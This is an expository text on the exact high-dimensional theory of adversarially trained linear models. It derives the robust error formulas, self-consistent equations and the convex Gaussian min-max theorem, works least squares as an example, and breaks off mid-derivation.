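# Exact high-dimensional theory of adversarially trained linear models: self-consistent equations, the replica method and Gordon's min-max theorem

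## Adversarial training of linear models and its errors

Adversarial training fits a statistical model so that it still works when someone makes small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. An input changed this way is called an adversarial example. In the best-known one, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people still saw a panda, but a neural network gave it another label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, use this example to distinguish attacks that leave the right answer intact from attacks that change it. Adversarial training replaces each training example with the worst version an attacker could produce and fits the model to those. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, counts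 it among the most effective and persistent defences.

Most of the practical interest in adversarial training is in deep networks, where the evidence for it is largely experimental. A linear model, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its features, is simple enough for exact calculation and is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that this vulnerability is a counterexample to the idea that the nonlinearity of deep networks causes adversarial examples. When the data are random and the numbers of examples and features are both large, the errors of an adversarially trained linear model converge to values given by a few scalar equations.

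### The training objective

The data are $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ features and, in classification, the label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The model has a weight vector $w$ and predicts the sign of the score $\langle w, x\rangle/\sqrt d$. (The $\sqrt d$ keeps the score of order one when the individual features and weights are of order one.) Adversarial training, also known as robust empirical risk minimisation, chooses the weights by solving a min-max problem. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, write it as

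$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ g\!\left(y_i\,\frac{\langle w, x_i+\delta_i\rangle}{\sqrt d}\right)+\lambda\, r(w).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of the $i$-th input, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may give it. The argument of $g$ is the margin, which is positive when the model predicts the correct label. The loss $g$ is convex and never increases with the margin; the usual choices are the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-t})$ and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-t)$. The last term is a regulariser, which penalises large weights with strength $\lambda$.

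The norm in the constraint determines which perturbations the attacker can make. An $\ell_\infty$ constraint lets the attacker change every feature simultaneously by up to $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ constraint limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which the attacker may concentrate on a few features.

The learner has clean training data and simulates attacks that will occur only at test time. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, contrast this with the problem in which an attacker tampers with the training set. "Robust" therefore refers here to perturbed inputs and not, as in the older statistical usage, to outliers in the training data. The same high-dimensional mathematics applies to both kinds of robustness.

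### Solving the inner maximisation

The min-max problem looks like two nested optimisations, one of them over $n$ separate vectors. For a linear model the inner one has a formula. The perturbation affects the score only through the single number $\langle w,\delta\rangle$, so the attacker's whole power over a given model comes down to how large that number can get. The name for this quantity, per unit of budget, is the dual norm of the weights:

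$$\|w\|_{*}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\langle w,\delta\rangle .$$

When the attacker's norm is $\ell_p$, Hölder's inequality gives $|\langle w,\delta\rangle|\le\|\delta\|_p\,\|w\|_{p^*}$ with $1/p+1/p^*=1$, and some $\delta$ always attains the bound. So the dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_{p^*}$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute weights.

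In classification the loss never increases with the margin, so the worst perturbation is the one that makes the margin smallest. Hölder's inequality gives the answer at once:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle \;=\; y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}.$$

*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) gives perturbations that achieve it. For $\ell_\infty$, the attacker shifts each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin, $\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. For $\ell_2$, the attacker lowers the margin by shifting the input a distance $\varepsilon$ parallel to the weight vector, $\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,w/\|w\|_2$. Neither perturbation depends on $x$, so the same one is the worst case for every input of a given class.

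Substituting the minimum back removes the inner problem:

$$\min_w\ \sum_{i=1}^n g\!\left(\frac{y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}}{\sqrt d}\right)+\lambda\,r(w).$$

The problem is still convex because the expression inside $g$ is concave in $w$ and $g$ is convex and non-increasing. The exact theory relies on this convexity.

Adversarial training of a linear model is nearly ordinary training plus a penalty on $\|w\|_{p^*}$, except that the norm sits inside the loss. With the hinge loss, a training point that stays beyond margin 1 even under attack contributes nothing, however large the weights are. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation*, Xie and Huo (2024) show that, to first order in the attack budget $\varepsilon$, an $\ell_\infty$ attack adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ times the average absolute slope of the loss over the training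 set, so the strength of the penalty depends on how well the model currently fits.

Regression needs a slightly different argument, since the squared loss punishes errors in both directions. Leaving out the $\sqrt d$ for the moment, the attacker can move the prediction $\langle w,x\rangle$ to any point within $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ of where it was, and nowhere else. Sabelli uses this fact, in the $\ell_2$ case, to turn the inner problem into a search over one number for any loss whatever; if the loss is convex, the maximum lies at an end of the interval. For the squared loss the worse end is the one that lengthens the residual, so

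$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\bigl(y-\langle x+\delta,w\rangle\bigr)^2=\bigl(|y-\langle x,w\rangle|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\bigr)^2 .$$

With an $\ell_2$ attack, $\|w\|_*$ is the Euclidean length of $w$. Ribeiro and colleagues prove the formula for every norm. Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared residual and two further terms. The term $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$ resembles the ridge regression penalty when the attack is $\ell_2$, and the cross term $2\varepsilon\|w\|_*|y-\langle x,w\rangle|$ makes the penalty depend on the size of the residuals. On a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the coefficients from $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso, which penalises $\|w\|_1$ and sets many weights exactly to zero.

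### The proportional limit

The model's error on new inputs depends on the trained weights $\hat w$, which depend on all $n$ random examples. Computing the error therefore requires some information about $\hat w$ as well as a closed form for the objective.

The classical approach to this question is to hold $d$ fixed and let $n$ grow. Xie and Huo do this for $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget that shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$, and show that the distance between the trained weights and the true ones falls like $n^{-1/2}$ if $\gamma\ge 1/2$, and like $n^{-\gamma}$ if the budget shrinks more slowly. In both cases the trained weights converge to the true ones, and the model's errors converge to those of the true weights.

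That picture fails when there are thousands of features and only a few times as many examples. If each of $d$ weights has an error of about $1/\sqrt n$, the squared errors add up to about $d/n$, which is small only if $n$ is much larger than $d$. For ordinary least squares with independent standard Gaussian features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance between fitted and true weights is exactly $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$. This vanishes as $n$ grows with $d$ fixed, but if $n=2d$, it tends to $\sigma^2$ as both grow.

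The proportional limit keeps this effect by letting $n$ and $d$ both tend to infinity while their ratio $\alpha=n/d$ stays fixed. The learner then always has $\alpha$ examples per unknown weight, and the weights never converge to the truth. Any average over the $d$ coordinates does converge, however. For instance, the normalised overlap $\frac1d\langle w_\star,\hat w\rangle$ between true and learned weights typically fluctuates by order $1/\sqrt d$ from one dataset to the next, so in the limit it is a fixed number. An error that depends only on such numbers is then fixed too. These limiting predictions can be accurate even at moderate dimension. Taheri and colleagues found that theirs agreed closely with simulations at $d=200$, averaged over 20 runs.

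Generalisation bounds, the other classical tool, hold for any data distribution. They limit the gap between training and test error using a measure of how flexible the model class is, often its Rademacher complexity (how well models in the class can match random signs). Vilucchio and colleagues derive such bounds alongside their exact results and say that they might not be numerically tight. For linear models with score $\langle w,x\rangle$ and weights of Euclidean length at most $W$, the leading term of their bound on the gap is $2W\max_i\|x_i\|_2/\sqrt n$. Inputs with unit-variance features have length about $\sqrt d$, so the term is about $2W/\sqrt\alpha$. With $W=1$ and $\alpha=1$ it is about 2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 400 examples per feature. Such bounds can suggest which regulariser to try, but they cannot determine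 whether the robust error is 0.30 or 0.40, or whether raising the training budget increases or reduces it.

### How strong an attack has to be

One more choice comes before the limit makes sense. The attack subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}/\sqrt d$ from the margin, and the two parts of the margin have to stay comparable as $d$ grows. Suppose the features have unit variance and the weights are spread over all coordinates with entries of order one. Then $\langle w,x\rangle/\sqrt d$ is of order one. The dual norm is

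$$\|w\|_{p^*}=\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^d|w_j|^{p^*}\Bigr)^{1/p^*}\approx\ \text{const}\times d^{1/p^*},$$

so the subtracted term is of order $\varepsilon\,d^{1/p^*-1/2}$. It stays of order one exactly when

$$\varepsilon=\tilde\varepsilon\; d^{\,1/2-1/p^*}$$

with $\tilde\varepsilon$ fixed. If $\varepsilon$ is of smaller order, the attack has no effect in the limit, and if it is of larger order, it flips every label. For $\ell_2$ attacks the exponent is zero and the budget is a constant. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks $p^*=1$ and the budget per feature falls as $1/\sqrt d$, which is the normalisation of Taheri and colleagues.

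Some papers give the features variance $1/d$ instead and drop the $\sqrt d$ from the score. The inputs and the budget then both shrink by a factor $\sqrt d$, so the rule becomes $\varepsilon=\tilde\varepsilon\,d^{-1/p^*}$, which describes the same attack as the earlier rule. Vilucchio and colleagues assume this scaling in their paper on consistent attacks.

In the preprint of the regularisation paper, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) mistakenly state the assumption for unit-variance features with $d^{1/p^*-1/2}$, the reciprocal of the power derived above. The two powers agree only for $\ell_2$. The margin in the proofs of the 2026 version, $y\langle w,x\rangle/\sqrt d-\varepsilon\|w\|_*/\sqrt d$, requires the exponent derived above.

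For $d=1000$ and $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$, a typical input has length about 31.6, so an $\ell_2$ attack can change it by up to 1.6 per cent of its length. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can move each feature by up to about 0.016 standard deviations. The worst-case $\ell_2$ attack shifts the score by half of the score's standard deviation. A random perturbation of the same length would barely change the score, because it would be nearly perpendicular to the weights.

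### Errors from three numbers

The standard error of a classifier is the share of clean inputs that it gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly until somebody attacks them, and the robust error is the sum of the two:

$$E_{\rm rob}=E_{\rm gen}+E_{\rm bnd}.$$

Computing these errors requires a model of how labels are generated. In the teacher model, the label of $x$ is the sign of the sum of $\langle w_\star,x\rangle/\sqrt d$ and Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$, where $w_\star$ is an unknown vector of teacher weights. The limit of $\|w_\star\|_2^2/d$ is denoted by $\rho$. The features are independent standard Gaussians, and this assumption makes the results below exact.

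Three summary statistics of the learned weights then suffice:

$$m=\tfrac1d\langle w_\star,\hat w\rangle,\qquad q=\tfrac1d\|\hat w\|_2^2,\qquad P=\tfrac1d\|\hat w\|_{p^*}^{p^*}.$$

The first is the overlap with the teacher, the second the squared length per coordinate, and the third the size in the dual norm of the attack. They suffice because a fresh input $x$ affects the errors only through two numbers, the teacher's noisy score $u$ and the learner's score $z=\langle\hat w,x\rangle/\sqrt d$. Since $x$ is independent of $\hat w$, these scores are jointly Gaussian, with variances $\rho+\tau^2$ and $q$ and covariance $m$.

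The model errs on a clean input when $u$ and $z$ have opposite signs. For a Gaussian pair with correlation $\kappa=m/\sqrt{(\rho+\tau^2)q}$ this happens with probability

$$E_{\rm gen}=\frac1\pi\arccos\kappa .$$

Without label noise, $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the learned and teacher weights, and the formula gives $\theta/\pi$, the fraction of inputs that the two hyperplanes classify differently.

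An attack lowers $yz$ by $\tilde\varepsilon P^{1/p^*}$. It therefore turns a correct answer into a wrong one exactly when $0<yz\le\tilde\varepsilon P^{1/p^*}$. Measure the distance from the decision boundary in standard deviations of the score, $\nu=|z|/\sqrt q$, and let $t=\tilde\varepsilon P^{1/p^*}/\sqrt q$ be the attacker's reach in the same units. Given $\nu$, the model is right with probability $\Phi(\kappa\nu/\sqrt{1-\kappa^2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Integrating over the inputs within reach gives

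$$E_{\rm bnd}=2\int_0^{t}\frac{e^{-\nu^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\kappa\,\nu}{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}\right)d\nu .$$

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024, *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*) and later Vilucchio and colleagues state the same result with the complementary error function in place of $2\Phi$. The budget in $t$ is the attacker's budget at test time. The training budget may differ, and it affects the result only through $m$, $q$ and $P$.

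For example, with no label noise, an $\ell_2$ attack with $\tilde\varepsilon=0.5$, and learned weights at cosine 0.8 to the teacher, the standard error is $\arccos(0.8)/\pi\approx0.205$. For an $\ell_2$ attack $P$ equals $q$, so the reach is $t=0.5$ whatever the length of the weights. The integral is about 0.240, and the robust error is 0.444.

About 38.3 per cent of all inputs lie in the band around the boundary that the attacker can reach, and under attack the model misclassifies every one of them. Inputs in the band that the model already got wrong without an attack make up 14.3 per cent of all inputs, and another 6.1 per cent are misclassified outside it. If the teacher's own weights replace the learned ones, the standard error drops to zero, but the band is as wide as before, so the robust error is still 0.383. No linear classifier can do better against this attack. Most of the robust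 error of 0.444 is therefore due to the attacker's budget, and only about 0.06 comes from imperfect learning. Part of the attack's contribution is an artefact of the definition, which holds the label fixed even when the perturbation carries the input across the teacher's own boundary.

The comparison also shows that a smaller angle to the teacher lowers the standard error. At fixed reach, it raises the boundary error, because more of the inputs near the boundary are classified correctly before the attack. Vilucchio and colleagues make the same observation in terms of the cosine of the angle, which reverses both directions because the cosine falls as the angle grows.

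For attacks other than $\ell_2$, the third statistic also matters. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack the reach is $\tilde\varepsilon P/\sqrt q$ with $P=\|\hat w\|_1/d$, which depends on how the weights are spread. The table fixes $\tilde\varepsilon$ at 0.5 and the cosine at 0.8, which gives a standard error of 0.205 in every row.

| Attack | Learned weights | Reach $t$ | Boundary error | Robust error |
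|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | any | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.444 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Gaussian entries | 0.40 | 0.187 | 0.392 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | one tenth non-zero, equal size | 0.16 | 0.068 | 0.273 |

Two classifiers with the same accuracy on clean inputs can differ this much under attack because one has its weight on fewer features.

Regression with a linear teacher uses the same statistics. The squared distance between the learned and true weights is $\rho-2m+q$ per coordinate. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, show that this distance, the noise level and the length of $\hat w$ determine the squared error both on clean data and under $\ell_2$ attacks.

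### Proximal operators and Moreau envelopes

The classification formulas hold for any linear classifier whose weights do not depend on the test input, but they do not give the values of $m$, $q$ and $P$ for adversarially trained weights. Those values solve a closed system of scalar equations, called the self-consistent equations, which researchers derive either from Gordon's min-max theorem or by the replica method of statistical physics. Both derivations lead to the same two objects from convex analysis.

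Take a convex function $f$, a point $\omega$ and a number $V>0$, and consider the cost of moving from $\omega$ to $x$:

$$\frac{(x-\omega)^2}{2V}+f(x).$$

The proximal operator $\mathcal P_{Vf}(\omega)$ is the $x$ that minimises this objective, and the Moreau envelope $\mathcal M_{Vf}(\omega)$ is the minimum value. The minimiser balances staying close to $\omega$ against making $f$ small, and a larger $V$ reduces the penalty for moving away from $\omega$.

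The absolute value, $f(x)=|x|$, is the simplest useful case. Its proximal operator moves $\omega$ towards zero by $V$, or to zero if $|\omega|\le V$. With $V=1$ and $\omega=3$, the minimiser is $2$ and the envelope is $\tfrac12+2=2.5$. With $V=1$ and $\omega=0.5$, the minimiser is $0$ and the envelope is $0.125$. As a function of $\omega$, the envelope is a smoothed absolute value, quadratic near zero and linear further out. Its derivative is $(\omega-\mathcal P_{Vf}(\omega))/V$, which is $1$ at $\omega=3$, matching the slope of $|\omega|$.

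In the self-consistent equations $f$ is the loss at a single training point. One can read $\omega$ as the score that the point would get from weights trained without it, and the proximal value as its score once training has taken it into account; $V$ measures how far one example can pull its own score. An attack changes very little in this picture. For a point with label $+1$ it replaces $g(x)$ by $g(x-c)$, where $c=\tilde\varepsilon P^{1/p^*}$, and a change of variable gives

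$$\mathcal P_{Vg(\cdot-c)}(\omega)=c+\mathcal P_{Vg}(\omega-c).$$

The adversary thus enters the loss side of the equations as a shift by $c$. Because $c$ contains $P$, which depends on the trained weights, adversarial training requires an equation for $P$ that is not needed in ordinary training.

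## Gordon's min-max theorem and its convex version

Gordon's min-max theorem compares two random optimisation problems. The first, like the training problem, contains an $n\times d$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries. The second contains only two Gaussian vectors, of lengths $n$ and $d$, and is often simple enough to solve by hand. The theorem converts a lower bound on the optimal value of the second problem into a lower bound for the first. For convex problems there is a matching upper bound, so the two optimal values agree in the proportional limit. A short additional argument extends the agreement to properties of the solution, such as its length or its overlap with the teacher weights.

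### The primary and auxiliary problems

A linear model uses its data matrix $X$ only through the products $Xw$, and any convex loss is a maximum of affine functions of these products. The simplest example is the Euclidean norm, $\|Xw\|=\max_{\|u\|\le1}u^\top Xw$, where the best $u$ points in the direction of $Xw$. Minimising a convex loss therefore becomes a min-max problem in which the random matrix appears in a single term. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, call this the primary problem:

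$$\mathcal C(G)=\min_{w\in S_w}\max_{u\in S_u}\ \bigl\{u^\top Gw+\psi(w,u)\bigr\}.$$

The matrix $G$ has independent standard Gaussian entries, $w$ ranges over a set of $d$-dimensional vectors and $u$ over a set of $n$-dimensional ones. The function $\psi$ collects everything that does not involve $G$, such as a regulariser. The auxiliary problem has the same sets and the same $\psi$, but a different random term:

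$$\mathcal A(g,h)=\min_{w\in S_w}\max_{u\in S_u}\ \bigl\{\|w\|\,g^\top u+\|u\|\,h^\top w+\psi(w,u)\bigr\}.$$

In this section, $g$ and $h$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors of dimensions $n$ and $d$, the loss is $\ell$, and all norms are Euclidean. If the lengths of $w$ and $u$ are fixed, the new random term is linear in each vector. The best directions are then often easy to find, which leaves an optimization over the two lengths.

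### Comparing the two Gaussian processes

Without $\psi$, each objective is a Gaussian process, which here means a family of jointly Gaussian variables, one for every pair $(w,u)$. All of them have mean zero, so their covariances determine everything. For the primary process, independence of the entries of $G$ gives

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(u^\top Gw)(u'^\top Gw')\bigr]=(u^\top u')(w^\top w').$$

For the auxiliary process the covariance is

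$$\|w\|\|w'\|\,(u^\top u')+\|u\|\|u'\|\,(w^\top w').$$

Setting $w=w'$ and $u=u'$ shows that the variances differ: $\|u\|^2\|w\|^2$ for the primary process and twice that for the auxiliary one. Gordon's comparison needs equal variances, so one adds $\gamma\|w\|\|u\|$ to the primary process, where $\gamma$ is one more independent standard Gaussian. The extra term raises the covariance by $\|w\|\|w'\|\|u\|\|u'\|$. Subtracting the auxiliary covariance from the result leaves a product:

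$$\bigl(\|w\|\|w'\|-w^\top w'\bigr)\bigl(\|u\|\|u'\|-u^\top u'\bigr)\ \ge 0 .$$

Both factors are non-negative by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the first is zero when $w=w'$. So for any fixed $w$, the two processes have the same joint distribution over all $u$, and their inner maxima have the same distribution. The processes differ only in the correlations between values at different $w$, which are larger for the primary process with its extra term.

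Larger correlations make for a higher minimum. A hundred independent standard Gaussians have a minimum of about $-2.5$ on average, whereas a hundred copies of the same Gaussian have a minimum that averages zero. The auxiliary problem, with its weaker correlations across $w$, therefore tends to have the lower optimal value. Gordon proved this for min-max problems in general. If $\tilde{\mathcal C}$ is the optimal value of the primary problem with the extra term, then for every number $c$

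$$\Pr(\tilde{\mathcal C}<c)\ \le\ \Pr(\mathcal A\le c).$$

The inequality still holds with the function $\psi$ included because $\psi$ shifts both processes by the same amount at each $(w,u)$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues first prove the inequality for finite sets of vectors, then extend it to continuous sets using finer and finer grids.

The training problem has no term $\gamma\|w\|\|u\|$, and removing it costs a factor of 2. The variable $\gamma$ is negative with probability one half, independently of $G$. When it is negative, the extra term lowers the objective everywhere, so $\tilde{\mathcal C}\le\mathcal C$. Hence $\Pr(\tilde{\mathcal C}<c)$ is at least $\tfrac12\Pr(\mathcal C<c)$, and

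$$\Pr(\mathcal C<c)\ \le\ 2\Pr(\mathcal A\le c).$$

The factor hardly matters, because the bound is only of interest when the right-hand side is close to zero.

The best-known application concerns the smallest singular value of $G$, which is the minimum of $\|Gw\|$ over unit vectors $w$. It is a primary problem with $\psi=0$ and with $w$ and $u$ both on unit spheres. The auxiliary objective is $g^\top u+h^\top w$. The best $u$ points along $g$ and the best $w$ points against $h$, so $\mathcal A=\|g\|-\|h\|$, which is close to $\sqrt n-\sqrt d$. From this Thrampoulidis and colleagues obtain

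$$\Pr\bigl(\sigma_{\min}(G)<\sqrt n-\sqrt d-t\bigr)\le 4e^{-t^2/4}.$$

For $n=400$, $d=100$ and $t=5$, the smallest singular value is at least 5 with probability above 99 per cent. The bound is sharp to leading order, because $\sigma_{\min}/\sqrt n$ converges to $1-\sqrt{d/n}$ when $n$ exceeds $d$ and both grow in proportion.

Exchanging the dimensions in the same example shows that the inequality is one-sided. If $n=100$ and $d=400$, the matrix sends some unit vectors to zero, so the primary value is exactly 0. The auxiliary value is about $10-20=-10$. Gordon's lower bound still holds but is a poor estimate of the primary value. The gap arises because the sphere is not convex. If $u$ may be anywhere in the unit ball, it can be 0, and the auxiliary value is also 0.

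### How convexity gives the other side

Suppose now that $S_w$ and $S_u$ are convex and that $\psi$ is convex in $w$ and concave in $u$. The minimax theorem then allows the minimum and maximum in the primary problem to change places without changing the optimal value. After a change of sign,

$$-\mathcal C(G)=\min_{u\in S_u}\max_{w\in S_w}\ \bigl\{-u^\top Gw-\psi(w,u)\bigr\}.$$

This is another primary problem, with $u$ and $w$ in each other's roles. The matrix $-G$ has the same distribution as $G$, so Gordon's inequality applies and gives a lower bound on $-\mathcal C$, which is an upper bound on $\mathcal C$:

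$$\Pr(\mathcal C>c)\ \le\ 2\Pr\Bigl(\max_{u\in S_u}\min_{w\in S_w}\bigl\{\|w\|g^\top u+\|u\|h^\top w+\psi(w,u)\bigr\}\ge c\Bigr).$$

The problem on the right is the auxiliary problem with the maximum outside the minimum. For any function, the max-min is at most the min-max, so the right-hand side is at most $2\Pr(\mathcal A\ge c)$.

The proof thus needs min and max to be exchangeable with equality only in the primary problem. In the auxiliary problem the exchange may fail, since $\|w\|g^\top u$ is concave in $w$ wherever $g^\top u$ is negative, but the one-way inequality is enough there. The term $\gamma\|w\|\|u\|$ had to be removed first because the primary problem is not convex-concave with it, even for a well-behaved $\psi$.

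Together the two bounds make up the convex Gaussian min-max theorem (CGMT). For every $\mu$ and every $t>0$,

$$\Pr\bigl(|\mathcal C-\mu|>t\bigr)\ \le\ 2\Pr\bigl(|\mathcal A-\mu|\ge t\bigr).$$

If the auxiliary value concentrates near $\mu$, the primary value does too. The statement holds for every $n$ and $d$, not only in the limit. (Two displayed inequalities in the 2014 preprint have a sign the wrong way round; the proofs give the directions above.)

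The lower bound requires compact sets $S_w$ and $S_u$, a continuous $\psi$ and independent standard Gaussian entries in $G$, $g$ and $h$. The upper bound also requires convex sets and a convex-concave $\psi$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that convexity may not be necessary, since the proof uses it only to exchange the minimum and maximum. The function $\psi$ may be random, as long as it is independent of $G$. Label noise satisfies this condition, but labels that depend on the features do not, so in the teacher model one first has to separate the component of each input along the teacher weights, which determines the label, from the remaining components, which are independent of the label. The theorem does not cover non-convex losses, and non-Gaussian features need a separate universality argument.

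### From the optimal value to the minimiser

The optimal value is the training loss, but the standard and robust errors depend on the trained weights. In *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016) locate these weights by solving the auxiliary problem again over a smaller set.

Let $S$ be an open set in which one expects to find the minimiser, for instance all $w$ whose length is within 0.1 of a predicted value. Let $S^c$ be the rest of $S_w$. Restricting the minimisation to $S^c$ gives optimal values $\mathcal C_{S^c}$ and $\mathcal A_{S^c}$. Suppose there are constants $a$, $a'$ and $\eta>0$ with $a'\ge a+3\eta$ such that each of the following holds with probability at least $1-p$:

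$$\mathcal A<a+\eta,\qquad \mathcal A_{S^c}>a'-\eta .$$

The upper bound of the CGMT transfers the first statement to the primary problem, and Gordon's lower bound transfers the second. Each transfer at most doubles the probability of failure. With probability at least $1-4p$, then,

$$\mathcal C\ \le\ a+\eta\ <\ a'-\eta\ \le\ \mathcal C_{S^c}.$$

Any $w$ outside $S$ has a strictly worse training objective than the best one, so the minimiser lies in $S$.

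The set $S^c$ is usually not convex. In the example, it consists of the vectors that are too short or too long. The argument still holds because it requires only a lower bound on the minimum over $S^c$, and Gordon's inequality provides one without assuming convexity. We can also choose $S$ freely, so to find the overlap $m$ with the teacher weights instead of the length, we take $S^c$ to be the set of vectors with the wrong overlap.

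### Ordinary least squares from start to finish

Ordinary least squares is a good test because an exact answer is available. Let $y=Xw_\star+\sigma\xi$, where the $n\times d$ matrix $X$ and the noise vector $\xi$ have independent standard Gaussian entries. The score here is $\langle w,x\rangle$ without the factor $1/\sqrt d$, so that the error $v=w-w_\star$ has a length $r=\|v\|$ of order one. (With the factor restored, $r^2$ is the squared error per coordinate.)

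Minimising the norm of the residuals gives the same weights as minimising its square. In terms of $v$, the problem is

$$\min_v\|\sigma\xi-Xv\|=\min_v\max_{\|u\|\le1}\ \bigl\{-u^\top Xv+\sigma\,u^\top\xi\bigr\}.$$

This is a primary problem with $G=-X$ and $\psi=\sigma u^\top\xi$, which is linear in $u$ and does not depend on $v$. The auxiliary problem is

$$\min_v\max_{\|u\|\le1}\ \bigl\{(\|v\|g+\sigma\xi)^\top u+\|u\|\,h^\top v\bigr\}.$$

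For a given length of $u$, the best direction is along $\|v\|g+\sigma\xi$. The objective is then proportional to the length of $u$, and the maximum is at length 1 if the factor multiplying the length is positive and at length 0 otherwise. For a given length $r$ of $v$, the minimum is in the direction opposite to $h$. What remains is one minimisation over one number:

$$\min_{r\ge0}\ \max\bigl(0,\ \|rg+\sigma\xi\|-r\|h\|\bigr).$$

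The vector $rg+\sigma\xi$ has $n$ entries of variance $r^2+\sigma^2$, so its length is close to $\sqrt n\sqrt{r^2+\sigma^2}$. The length of $h$ is close to $\sqrt d$. After division by $\sqrt d$, the second expression inside the maximum converges to

$$F(r)=\sqrt\alpha\,\sqrt{r^2+\sigma^2}-r .$$

For $\alpha>1$ this function is positive and strictly convex. Setting its derivative to zero gives $\alpha r^2=r^2+\sigma^2$, so

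$$r_*^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha-1},\qquad F(r_*)=\sigma\sqrt{\alpha-1}.$$

We can check the minimum value using the residual sum of squares in least squares, which has mean $\sigma^2(n-d)$. The square root of this mean, divided by $\sqrt d$, is $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha-1}$.

At $\alpha=2$ the squared error equals the noise variance, so with $\sigma=1$ the predicted error length is $r=1$. $F$ is 1 there, about 1.08 at $r=0.5$ and about 1.05 at $r=1.5$. Excluding all errors within 0.5 of the predicted length therefore raises the auxiliary value by about 0.05, or by $0.05\sqrt d$ before dividing by $\sqrt d$. Random fluctuations in the undivided value stay of order one, so for large $d$ the error length of the trained weights cannot fall outside this range. The same argument works for any narrower range.

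The length of the error stabilises at much smaller $d$ than this argument can guarantee. At $d=1000$, the gap is about 1.6, similar in size to the fluctuations, yet the length typically varies by only about 3 per cent between datasets.

Least squares minimises over all of $\mathbb R^d$, which is not compact, so the theorem does not apply directly. The usual remedy is to restrict $v$ to a ball of radius $K>r_*$, say $K=2r_*$. The argument above then places every minimiser of the restricted problem well inside the ball. Because the objective is convex, such a minimiser also solves the unrestricted problem. No other minimiser can lie outside the ball, because every point on the segment joining the two would also be a minimiser, including points near the ball's surface, where the argument has excluded them.

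For comparison, the exact mean squared error is $\sigma^2d/(n-d-1)$. It is the average of $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X)^{-1}$, where $X^\top X$ has a Wishart distribution, and it is finite for $n>d+1$.

| $n$ | $d$ | Limit $\sigma^2/(\alpha-1)$ | Exact mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | $1.00\,\sigma^2$ | $1.11\,\sigma^2$ |
| 200 | 100 | $1.00\,\sigma^2$ | $1.01\,\sigma^2$ |
| 110 | 100 | $10.0\,\sigma^2$ | $11.1\,\sigma^2$ |
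| 1100 | 1000 | $10.0\,\sigma^2$ | $10.1\,\sigma^2$ |

The limit is within about 1 per cent at $d=100$ when $\alpha=2$, but needs a larger dimension when $\alpha$ is close to 1.

For $\alpha<1$ the function $F$ falls to zero at $r^2=\alpha\sigma^2/(1-\alpha)$ and is negative for larger $r$, so the auxiliary value there is zero. This matches the geometry, since with fewer examples than weights, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and $\alpha\sigma^2/(1-\alpha)$ is the limiting squared distance from $w_\star$ to the nearest of them. The optimal value no longer determines the error, and a regulariser or some other rule has to select a solution.

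### Losses other than the squared one

Least squares does not need the CGMT, but most losses have no formula for $\hat w$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues treat a general convex loss $\ell$ by making the residuals $s_i$ separate variables, with $u$ as the multiplier that enforces $s=y-Xw$. Optimising over directions as before produces a term proportional to $\|rg+\sigma\xi-s\|$, which couples all the residuals. The identity

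$$\|t\|=\min_{\tau>0}\Bigl\{\frac\tau2+\frac{\|t\|^2}{2\tau}\Bigr\}$$

replaces the norm by a sum of squares at the price of one more scalar. Each residual then has its own minimisation, of $(s_i-\omega_i)^2/(2V)+\ell(s_i)$ with $\omega_i=rg_i+\sigma\xi_i$. The minimum is the Moreau envelope $\mathcal M_{V\ell}(\omega_i)$, and this is how proximal operators enter the self-consistent equations.

Without a regulariser, setting the derivatives of the limiting scalar problem to zero gives two equations for $r$ and $V$:

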